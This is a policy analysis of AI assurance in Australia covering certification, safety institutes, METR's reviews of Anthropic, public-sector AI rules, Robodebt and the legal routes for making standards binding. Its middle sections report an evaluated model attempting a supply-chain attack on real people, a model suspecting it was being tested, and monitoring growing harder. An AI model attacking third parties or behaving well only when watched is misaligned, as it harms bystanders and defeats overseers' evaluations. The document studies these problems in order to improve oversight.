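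In general, a firm does not need accreditation to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, provided it does not mislead anyone. A customer who wants to rely on a certificate should check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier and which parts of the business the certificate covers.

The federal government recognises the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA) as the national accreditor of laboratories, as Lab Online's *NATA signs new five-year MOU with Commonwealth of Australia* (2024) reports. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing & Calibration* explains that accreditation to that standard shows customers that a laboratory's results are valid and reliable.

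Accredited testing could be very useful for hiring tools. An accredited laboratory could recruit trained people to label applications, keep the test data secret from suppliers, and report every attempt at the test. It would also have to record the exact version it tested. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI systems may produce different outputs from the same input over time, so a result from March may not describe the tool a retailer is using in October.

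For now, NATA writes mostly about what accreditation could do for AI. It also lists ISO/IEC 23894 among the documents that organisations can get accredited certification against. This looks like a mistake, because ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance on risk management.

### How a certified company can release an unsafe model

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had gained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. In July 2026, during a cyber security evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, its model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that victims get from a source they trust. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the targets were real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation.

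The certificate may have been correct despite the attack. Certification means that a company has a working system for managing AI, within the scope it chose, and that the auditor found no uncorrected major failures. A developer can list the risks it knows about, run every test in its procedures, have the right person sign the release, and still miss a dangerous behaviour that none of the tests provoked. The standard also lets the developer decide how much risk to accept, much as the retailer can choose its own limit on bias.

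The standard does require a certified developer to investigate and correct the cause of an attack like this one. The certifier could suspend the certificate if the developer refused, so a developer is more likely to lose its certificate for ignoring an incident than for causing one.

Charlton's comparison with airworthiness certificates does not fit ISO/IEC 42001 well. An airworthiness authority approves the aircraft, while a certificate for managing AI is closer to approval of the airline's maintenance department. Passengers should want the department approved as well as the aircraft, not instead of it. Management still matters a great deal for a deployer like the retailer, because many of its likely failures are organisational ones that an auditor can find, such as monitoring reports that nobody reads.

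### What the Australian AI Safety Institute can test

Judging a frontier model requires examining it. Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists analysing and testing new models as one of its three goals. It has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO.

Its publications include reports on two joint tests by an international network of similar institutes. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led both tests, and Australia contributed. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) examines how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers AI agents, including their potential to leak sensitive information or assist with fraud.

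Both reports came out before the government announced the institute in November 2025, so they are evidence of Australian expertise more than of the institute's own work. The network ran the exercises to develop better methods, and the reports don't give models a pass or fail that a company could use to choose between them. Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would deliver technical assessments and publish research, but it does not appear to have published a full evaluation of a particular frontier model.

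The institute's access to models is also uncertain. It has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, which it describes only as collaboration on safety and security. It is unclear from this description whether the institute can test models before release or see a developer's internal results, and such agreements are usually not legally binding. The proposed duty to allow independent evaluation, which White calls "third-party model evaluation", could make this cooperation a legal obligation.

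In the meantime, Australia depends heavily on partners. In April, ASD (2026), the signals directorate, advised Australian organisations on what Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview meant for their security. The directorate cited the first independent assessment of the model, which was British. A 2026 agreement between the Australian and British institutes covers information sharing, joint research and good practice in testing, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

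That is sensible for cyber attacks, since a model that can break into a British hospital's systems can break into an Australian one's. Other harms are more local. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in the National AI Plan that AI has perpetuated harmful stereotypes of First Nations people and misused their cultural property. British evaluators are unlikely to prioritise these harms, so a small Australian institute could add most by working on them.

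### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can also review a developer's own argument that its models are safe. The best-documented example involves Anthropic and METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously called this risk "very low".

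Anthropic's argument has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this review is hardly independent because Anthropic developed Claude.

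METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests on the models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training.

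Jurkovic and colleagues also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. These criticisms matter more than the agreement that the risk is "low". If the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are still limited, that reason will stop applying as they improve, and the next report would need much better evidence to reach the same conclusion.

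An earlier review had a similar result, and most of what it contributed was not in its headline conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the company's report alone. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded them.

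On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic had been able to block publication of the earlier October review, although it removed nothing from it.

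Better access made it harder for METR to publish its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

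The October review was published nearly in full, but its reviewers had seen fairly little evidence. METR had seen much more by November, though the public had to trust its interpretation of that evidence. Trusting METR is still better than trusting Anthropic, because METR was willing to disagree publicly about the threshold. An Australian regulator could improve on both reviews if Parliament let it read the redacted evidence in confidence.

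Other developers can avoid even this much scrutiny. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but this was a pilot with companies that had agreed to take part. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an international report, 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025, and their commitments are "difficult to verify externally".

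Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of auditing is premature, because developers do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If so, auditors cannot fix the weakness in the first premise. An accountant can check a company's profit because accounting standards define profit in detail, but "low catastrophic risk" has no comparable definition.

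### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it is being evaluated, a problem accountants do not have. In December 2026, the UK institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A driver who sees a police car may have been planning to stop at the red light anyway. But it weakens good results as evidence, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Imagine that an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerous. A safe model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that did not recognise the test would pass 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

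(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.03

After the model passes the test, the evaluator's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 3%, which is a useful reduction. If a dangerous model could recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 9.5%. Running ten times as many tests would not help much if the model recognised all of them.

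The reliability of test results depends mostly on whether the model can tell tests from real use. If it were just as likely to classify ordinary customer requests as tests, it could not save its bad behaviour for times when nobody was watching, and its test results would still be a fair guide. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often the model classifies real requests as tests, which requires records that only the developer has.

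Developers and reviewers knew about the problem before December. In March, METR (2026) warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic report that models' awareness of being evaluated might weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model reasons that its victims are simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way when Järviniemi and colleagues re-created the July incident, but its justifications were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model wrote about simulations. An Australian standard should do the same. Otherwise, developers could explain away nearly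 any failed test by saying that the model thought it was in a simulation.

Monitoring after release might compensate for weak tests, because it covers real work for customers. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. However, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Evaluators might then have to rely more on limits on what a model can access, which they can check without trusting its behaviour.

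### Independence, liability and staff

Organisations normally pay their own certifiers. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one, and with four accredited bodies a retailer has some choice. To limit this conflict of interest, the general standard for certifiers bars them from designing a client's management system and then certifying it, and requires somebody other than the auditor to make the final decision. These rules prevent the worst conflicts, but certifiers still have an incentive to be lenient to keep clients. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the assessor itself and charging the company for the work.

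An evaluator's independence depends on more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees are also based. Gyges thinks the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic could also take back any authority METR has over it.

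Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the evaluators' position seem more secure than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor after a bad report. Still, METR's reviews exposed weaknesses that Anthropic's own report had not made clear, so Gyges goes too far in treating METR's role as worthless or worse. The reviews gave outsiders better information, but they did not give anyone the power to act on it. The proposed Australian regulator could have that power if Parliament let it appoint evaluators, protect their access and delay a release when they found a serious problem.

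It is also unclear who would pay if an assessor got it wrong. If a certified retailer treated a job applicant unfairly, the applicant would have no contract with the certifier and would have to persuade a court that it owed them a duty of care. A similar dispute arose in Europe after the French manufacturer PIP used industrial silicone in breast implants while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. In 2017, the European Union's highest court held that such a certifier had no general duty to examine the implants, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A certifier of AI management could argue even more strongly that it was not hired to test the product.

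Parliament could make assessors liable for careless work, which would give them a reason to check more thoroughly. But if damages were unlimited, few firms would agree to assess a frontier model, and those that did would fill their reports with disclaimers. Compulsory insurance and a cap on damages would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary systems, but it is hard to see how any insurer would price the risk of a catastrophe.

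Staffing audits of deployers is manageable. If 2,000 Australian organisations each needed five days of auditing a year, and one auditor could do 150 days, the country would need about 67 full-time auditors. Certifiers could train that many within a few years. NATA's practice of using outside specialists as peer reviewers could also help, since universities and companies already employ people who understand AI testing.

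Frontier evaluators are much scarcer. Gyges considers METR too thinly staffed to check even Anthropic, and developers most want to hire the people best able to find a model's hidden abilities. Australia would be competing for these people on the institute's small budget.

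## How Australian governments check their own AI systems

Federal agencies must already do much of what the government only recommends to private businesses. They must name the people responsible for their AI and tell the public how they use it, and from 15 December 2026 they must assess their riskier systems before deploying them. These duties come from government policy, not an Act, so agencies aren't fined for ignoring them. Agencies also do nearly all of the checking themselves.

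### The national framework and the federal policy

On 21 June 2024, ministers from every Australian government met in Darwin and released the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*. It describes how to apply the eight AI Ethics Principles in practice and adds five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. In *National framework for artificial intelligence in government*, Gallagher, Husic and Dib (2024) promised that governments would align their own checks with it. But the cornerstones are only things governments "should consider", so each government still had to write the rules that bind its agencies.

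The federal rules are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The first version took effect on 1 September 2024, and its main requirements were an accountable official and a transparency statement. Version 2.0, in force since 15 December 2025, added several more requirements.

| Duty | What an agency has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | Make someone senior answerable for applying the policy | Carried over from the 2024 version |
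| Transparency statement | Publish how it uses AI, and update this every year | First statements due February 2025 |
| Strategic position | Decide how it will adopt AI, and tell staff | June 2026 |
| Owners and register | Name an owner for each AI use the policy covers, and list these uses | 15 December 2026 |
| Training | Train all staff in AI | 15 December 2026 |
| Impact assessment | Assess each new use the policy covers | Start by 15 December 2026 |
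| Existing uses | Check older systems and apply the same rules to them | 30 April 2027 |

Most of the new duties were therefore not yet due on 6 December 2026, and there is little evidence of how well they work. The policy binds departments and other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, but only encourages separate government corporations to follow it. It does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence agencies.

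The register is potentially the most useful of these records. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability* requires it to show what each system does, who owns it, how risky it is and when it was last assessed. Agencies must send the register to the DTA every six months but do not have to publish it, so the public has to rely on the much vaguer transparency statements.

The register also records whether an agency has applied the DTA's technical standard fully, partly or not at all. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Transformation Agency adopted technical standard for government's use of Artificial Intelligence*, the DTA adopted this standard on 31 July 2025 to guide agencies from buying or designing a system through to deployment. It labels its items "required" or "recommended". However, accountable officials only have to consider "strongly encouraging"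 its use, so an agency can skip even the required items, and the label seems misplaced. In Information Age's *Australia sets AI standards for public sector*, Lucy Poole, a DTA general manager, said the standard fits into what agencies already do and "isn't about adding more processes". Fitting into existing work probably makes agencies more willing to use it.

Agencies must also have a way to manage AI incidents. The Digital Transformation Agency counts an event as an incident if it causes harm and results from an agency, or someone acting under its direction, developing or using AI. OpenAI's entry into the Medicare portal would fall outside this definition because OpenAI was running the model. Agencies can add other kinds of incident to their own lists, and they have had good reason to do so since June 2026.

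### A tool that ranks welfare claims

Suppose a department receives 100,000 claims a year for a welfare payment. It wants an AI tool that picks out the claims most likely to contain an error, so that staff can review them before paying.

The department first checks whether the policy covers the tool. A grammar checker would normally be too minor, but this tool is covered because it uses personal data, and it may also influence decisions about people's payments. The department must start the assessment while designing the tool and finish before anyone uses it.

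An assessing officer fills in the form, an approving officer signs it, and an accountable owner is responsible for the tool. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, the owner may also serve in one of the other two roles. The manager who wants the tool could therefore approve its assessment, so the process does not guarantee independent approval.

The form has 12 sections. The first covers what the tool does and, if AI will automate a decision under an Act, the legal authority for doing so. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns that such automation generally needs express permission in legislation, and recommends legal advice. The department might skip the question about legal authority on the grounds that its tool only ranks claims and a person makes each decision. In the second section, the department compares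 the tool with non-AI alternatives, such as reviewing a random sample of claims.

The third section covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and loss of access to services. For each one, the department estimates the likelihood and consequences and reads a rating off a grid. This rating is for the "inherent" risk, before any new safeguards. The highest of the eight becomes the rating for the whole tool.

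If 2% of the 100,000 claims contained an error, and the tool flagged 70% of those and 8% of the correct ones, it would flag 1,400 claims with errors and 7,840 without. About 85% of the people whose payments it delayed would have done nothing wrong. Under the DTA's descriptions, delays for "a modest number of users" count as a moderate consequence, while ongoing delays and widespread distress count as major. The department has to decide whether 7,840 people are a modest number. The DTA advises choosing the higher rating when in doubt, which is good advice, but an official with a deadline may overlook reasons for doubt.

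The rating determines what happens next, as the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* explains.

| Highest inherent risk | What the department has to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Get the approving officer's agreement to stop after section 4, then monitor the tool in use |
| Medium | Complete all 12 sections, and consider putting a board or senior executive in charge |
| High | Complete all 12 sections, tell the accountable official why the risk is high, and put a board or senior executive in charge; after deciding to deploy, tell the DTA and review the tool at least once a year |

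A department that gets a medium or high rating can also abandon the tool or narrow its purpose until the risk is low. For example, it could use the tool only to speed up the simplest claims and let staff choose which ones to review.

A "high" rating brings a use case to the attention of senior staff, but nobody outside the agency has to approve it. The agency notifies the DTA by email, and the DTA states that this is "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". An agency can be stricter, because the policy lets it use its own assessment process as long as the risk ratings are at least as high.

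Suppose the department rates its tool as high risk and goes on to the full assessment. In section 5, it has to define fairness and choose how to measure it. The tool might flag people with irregular work more often because their income is harder to verify, and the department would have to decide how large a difference it could defend. In section 6, which covers data and testing, the DTA asks agencies only to consider setting acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable". The government dropped those same words from its advice to business in 2025.

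Sections 7 and 8 cover privacy, security and explanations, and section 9 covers the right to object. When AI materially influences a decision that significantly affects someone, the department should tell that person and explain how to challenge the decision. It should also do this when a person has the final say but relies on the tool's analysis. A claimant could then ask another officer to review the decision, or go to a tribunal. Someone in the department must also be able to answer a court's questions about what the tool did, which would be difficult if only the supplier understood it.

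The remaining sections cover human rights, accountability and legal advice, and end with a rating of the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards. After deployment, the department must monitor the tool and review the assessment if the tool's use changes materially. For instance, the old assessment would no longer be adequate if the tool started to calculate debts as well as rank claims.

General-purpose products are harder to assess. A department that gives its staff Microsoft Copilot can assess it as a single system at its highest level of risk, or assess each use separately. Separate assessments are more precise, but the department can only assess the uses it knows about.

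### Outside review in New South Wales

In 2022, New South Wales (NSW) became the first government in the world to make an AI assurance framework compulsory for its agencies, according to Information Age's *National AI framework urges states to put people first*. The current version, the AI Assessment Framework, also begins with self-assessment. The main difference is that high-risk systems go to an AI Review Committee outside the agency that wants to use them.

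In July 2024, *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (NSW Government, 2024) included questions for agencies to identify a "potential elevated risk". One was whether the system produced or directly influenced a government decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as issuing a fine. Others were whether it could act without a person starting it, and whether it automated a critical step in a decision. A state tool that ranked applications for public housing would probably meet at least one of these tests, even if staff made the final decision.

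NSW has since tried to rely less on the judgement of the person filling in the form. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* describes a spreadsheet, designed with CSIRO's Data61, that sorts systems into risk categories and automatically identifies the riskier ones for mandatory review. A public chatbot that collects sensitive personal information or influences advice counts as high-risk, whatever the agency thinks. The federal form has no equivalent rule, and the NSW one would be worth copying for tools that affect welfare payments.

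The NSW Office for AI expects the spreadsheet to cut assessment time from days to less than 30 minutes. That is welcome for a tool that summarises meetings. But the spreadsheet depends on the answers officials type into it, and half an hour is not long enough to find out whether a housing tool treats single parents unfairly, so the review afterwards has to check for that.

### Evidence from agencies

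The DTA tested a draft of its impact assessment with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024 and revised it after their feedback. A pilot like this can show whether officials understand the questions, but not whether the form stops bad systems. Agencies that volunteer are also probably keener than the rest.

The transparency statements are older, and anyone can read them. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons found in its *AI transparency in government leaderboard* that only 60% of the agencies required to publish one met the deadline of 28 February 2025. The APS AI Tracker, part of a university project that follows these statements, lists 126 agencies in *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. By June 2026, 112 of them had published a statement, 11 were exempt and three had yet to publish.

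The content of the statements is less impressive. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) read 110 statements, some of them voluntary, gathered in the second half of 2025. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, which the DTA requires agencies to cover, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI. In five cases, the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI. They also found no statement for 30 bodies that might be bound by the policy, including the National Disability Insurance Agency.

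The DTA's wording is partly at fault. Agencies have to classify uses in which people might interact directly with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without a human checking the results. The Treasury answered that it does not use AI in this way. Weatherall and colleagues point out that this could mean that the public never interacts with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them significantly but a person is involved. Nineteen statements similarly repeat or paraphrase the DTA's wording. These agencies have met the requirement but disclosed little, and the best remedy would be to split the requirement into separate questions.

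The DTA also does not seem to have checked compliance very closely. Weatherall and colleagues understood the DTA to believe that all 92 agencies on its list had complied. But one of them, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, had ceased operations in 2014, and the researchers could find no website or statement for it.

Ben Swift of the Australian National University started the APS AI Tracker in November 2025. It saves a copy of every statement each day and compares the wording. Swift (2025) reports in *APS AI Tracker* that many agencies use almost all of the DTA's own statement and change a few names or systems. By June 2026, the tracker had found 175 clusters of shared passages, and one agency's statement contained no original wording.

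Shared wording does not necessarily mean that one agency copied another. Two agencies may use the same sentence because it is true of both, and the tracker can count a heading such as "Artificial intelligence transparency statement" as shared text. It also missed the first nine months, when agencies were writing their original statements. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data*, the tracker can show which agency it first recorded using a passage but not who wrote it. Still, the figures suggest that many agencies treated the statement as a form to complete.

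The tracker reveals more about how agencies' statements change. In February 2026, the Department of Veterans' Affairs disclosed that it was using AI to analyse text in veterans' claims, with staff still making the decisions. It removed its promises to monitor how staff use AI and to review the statement every year in the same revision, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The federal policy still requires the yearly review, but veterans would not learn that from the new statement. The Department of Social Services was more open, adding a table of its progress on the new policy. Most items were still "in development", with deadlines running to December 2026.

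An auditor can check whether an agency's practice matches its transparency statement. In February 2025, the Auditor-General found that the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI were only partly effective, and that nearly three-quarters of its AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. King & Wood Mallesons had picked out the same office's transparency statement as one of the best. A good statement evidently doesn't guarantee good management, so the audit is much better evidence of practice, although it covers a single agency and mostly predates the current policy. Parliament's public accounts committee also reported on AI in the public sector that month, and called for a joint parliamentary committee to oversee it continuously.

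The government has scrapped a promised AI advisory body that was meant to help agencies (Johnson 2026, *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*). Neither the policy nor the DTA's standard for the statements sets any consequence for breaking the rules. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that courts would step in, because judges are traditionally reluctant to give people a remedy when an agency has breached only a policy.

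### Would these rules have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt is the obvious test of these checks because it was a failure of government automation that harmed some of the poorest people in the country. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people who had received too much welfare. The payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period, so Robodebt treated people as having earned the same amount every fortnight.

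Someone who was unemployed for 13 fortnights, correctly received welfare, and then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year would have an annual income of $26,000. The system would divide this by 26 and treat them as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing and claimed welfare. It would then calculate a debt, and they would have to find old payslips to disprove it. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

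The current federal policy might not have applied to Robodebt, because it covers only AI. Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26, which is not AI on most definitions. A department could therefore run the same scheme today without filling in the form the policy requires, although administrative law and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions would still apply. The Attorney-General's Department is working on a law for automated decisions that could close this gap.

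If the department had filled in the form anyway, testing should have exposed the problem quickly. Officials who wanted to know whether the calculations were right could have taken old cases with complete payslips and compared the real debts with the calculated ones, which requires no expertise in AI. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, a random sample of 50 would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one mistake.

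The legal questions are the most relevant to Robodebt, because they concern whether the department has the authority to do what it plans. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. The form might not have revealed that advice. It asks whether an agency has sought or obtained legal advice, but the DTA tells officials to summarise only the subject, not the content, so that the advice stays confidential. An official could truthfully answer "yes" and write "calculation of debts", and an approving officer who read only the form would not learn that the lawyers thought the scheme unlawful.

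Keeping legal advice confidential makes sense, because an agency that had to publish it might stop asking for it. But the approving officer could be required to read the advice and sign a statement that the system is lawful. That would make it much harder for senior officials to claim later that they had not known.

The right to object would also have helped less than it appears to. Robodebt's victims could already appeal, and from 2017 some won in a tribunal that found averaging was not a proper basis for a debt. The department did not appeal against those decisions, but kept raising debts against other people. A right of review helps the people who use it, but most people who get an official debt letter assume the government calculated the debt correctly. The assessment would be stronger if an agency had to suspend a system after losing several similar cases.

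A high rating would have put a board or senior executive in charge and required a yearly review. But senior officials were part of the problem with Robodebt. The scheme promised large savings, ministers defended it in public, and doubts raised inside the government had no effect. Fairness measures and accuracy tests can't make a department listen to bad news. The NSW model is better here, because a committee outside the department has less to lose by objecting. To stop another Robodebt, however, the committee would need to see the legal advice, have the power to halt the scheme, and review systems that use simple arithmetic as well as AI.

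## How a standard becomes legally binding

An agency that ignores the federal AI policy does not break any Act, but Parliament could make much of the policy enforceable with few changes to its wording. Governments therefore often don't have to choose between standards and legislation. Many Australian laws take their detail from technical standards, and the way a law adopts a standard affects who has to prove what, who controls later changes, and sometimes who can afford to read the rules.

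### Five routes

| Route | Effect | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A law names a standard and makes some or all of it compulsory | The regulator normally has to prove a breach, though the law can make companies keep evidence of compliance |
| Presumption of conformity | Following a named standard counts as meeting the law, unless someone shows otherwise | The company proves that it followed the standard; a challenger then has to prove that it broke the law anyway |
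| Safe harbour | Following a named standard protects a company from liability, even if something goes wrong | The company has to prove that it qualifies |
| Contract | A buyer makes a standard one of the terms | Whoever sues has to prove the breach and any loss |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court uses a standard to judge what a careful business would have done | The injured person has to prove carelessness |

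If an Act incorporated a test written by IT-043, a retailer would break the law by using a hiring tool that had not passed it, even if the tool were perfectly fair. Under a presumption of conformity, the Act would set the goal itself, such as a gap of at most 5 points, and passing IT-043's test would count as meeting it. The retailer could use another test, but the presumption would not apply. A rejected applicant could rebut the presumption by showing that the tool's real gap was 12 points. The European Union relies on a presumption of conformity for AI.

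A safe harbour would leave that applicant with nothing to rebut. The Australian Consumer Law has a similar rule, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a safety defect if it proves that the goods had the defect only because they complied with a mandatory standard. This is fair because the manufacturer had no choice. A safe harbour for complying with TS 12791 would be much less fair, because the retailer could choose a tolerance of 20 points, write down its reasons and escape liability. Some American states offer safe harbours for AI, so Australian companies may well ask for one.

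A contract can impose a standard without a new Act. For larger federal purchases, the Commonwealth Procurement Rules already require bidders to show that they can meet any Australian Standard that applies. A department could therefore require its AI suppliers to meet AS ISO/IEC 42001. But generally only the parties can enforce a contract, so a citizen harmed by the AI could not sue the supplier for ignoring the standard.

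In a negligence case, courts may treat even guidance that nobody has adopted as evidence of what a careful business does, though following it is not a complete defence and ignoring it does not prove carelessness. In *From patchwork to playbook*, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) advise businesses to treat the Guidance for AI Adoption "as a floor rather than a ceiling", mainly because they expect the rules to harden. Vague guidance is not much use to a claimant, however, because a failure to "consider" something is weaker evidence than a missing test report.

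### Button batteries

In December 2020, the Australian government made a mandatory safety standard for consumer goods that contain button batteries, which can kill small children who swallow them. Suppliers had to comply from 22 June 2022. The mandatory tests come from technical standards. Intertek, a product-testing company, lists nine that suppliers can use, covering goods from toys to lights.

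The government adopted only the parts it needed from AS/NZS 62368.1, a long standard on the safety of audio, video and computer equipment. The Australian Music Association (2022) lists three relevant clauses. The mandatory standard leaves out the rest, including the requirements on electric shock and fire.

The government wrote the main goal into the law itself: batteries must not come out during reasonably foreseeable use or misuse. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, says in its *Consumer goods (products containing button/coin batteries) safety standard* that suppliers "must be able to demonstrate" that their products comply. If a listed test does not suit a product, the supplier can use another that proves the same thing. The ACCC gives the example of a designer watch, for which a crush test may not be appropriate. Fixing the goal,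 allowing flexible tests and requiring suppliers to keep the evidence would also work well for hiring tools.

At first, the ACCC enforced the rules with infringement notices and an undertaking from a company, according to Mallesons' *ACCC issues first proceedings for non-compliance with mandatory button battery standards* (2025). The first court case was against City Beach, a clothing chain with about 70 stores that also sold cheap toys and gadgets. It sold 57,278 products that broke the safety standard, a related standard on warning labels, or both. In 2025, a judge fined it $14 million, and on 19 August 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed its appeal in *Fewstone Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2026).

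The fine came to about $244 per product and more than half of City Beach's average annual profit, although the company had made little from the sales. The maximum fine for most of the breaches was in effect $50 million each. The court also banned further breaches and ordered a compliance program, according to the ACCC's *City Beach ordered to pay $14 million in penalties*.

City Beach had not known that the standards existed and thought product safety was the manufacturer's job. Two suppliers had warned its buyers by email, and a state regulator had written to its head of commercial and compliance, but the directors apparently heard nothing until the ACCC wrote to head office in August 2023. A retailer that buys a hiring tool could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the developer had dealt with bias. The law on button batteries also holds the seller responsible, whereas the six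 frontier duties apply only to the developer.

### Smart devices

The government's approach to smart devices, such as internet-connected doorbells and baby monitors, is the closest precedent for AI because both began with voluntary principles. In 2020, the government published a voluntary code of thirteen principles for these devices. By 2021, it had found that many firms struggled to put voluntary, principles-based advice into practice, and began to consider a mandatory standard.

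Parliament passed the Cyber Security Act in 2024. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Security Standards for Smart Devices) Rules 2025* (2025) followed under that Act, and manufacturers have had to meet three requirements since 4 March 2026:

- give each device its own password or let the user set one
- publish a way to report security problems, and keep people who report them informed
- publish the date when security updates will end

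The Department of Home Affairs' *Security standards for smart devices and consumer grade rules* traces Australia's smart device standards to the first three principles of ETSI EN 303 645, a European technical standard, and to British regulations. Phones, computers, vehicles and medical products are exempt, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Rules 2025 for Smart Devices were adopted*.

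Ten of the thirteen principles did not become law, including those on encrypting communications, protecting personal data and making devices resilient to outages. The principle behind the third requirement was to keep software securely updated, but a manufacturer can meet the requirement by announcing that updates will end in six months.

An inspector can check a password or a web page in minutes, but testing resilience to outages requires a laboratory and some judgement. If the easily checked parts of AI guidance also become law first, duties to name a responsible person and publish a statement will probably be binding well before any limit on bias. Those duties would be progress, but they would do little for an applicant rejected by a biased tool.

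The sanctions are also fairly mild. Under the Act, the government can order a manufacturer to comply, then to stop selling a device, and then to recall it. It can also publicly name a company that ignores a recall notice. The British law allows fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. No Australian recall under these rules appears to have been made public in the first nine months.

Australia and Britain both rely on manufacturers to declare their own compliance. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that Britain also presumes products conform if they already follow the European standard. The Australian rules set out their requirements in full, so manufacturers can read them without buying anything. The drawback is that changes to the European standard have no effect on Australian law. Nemko, a testing company,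 dates the latest version of the European standard to September 2024, six months before Australia registered its rules.
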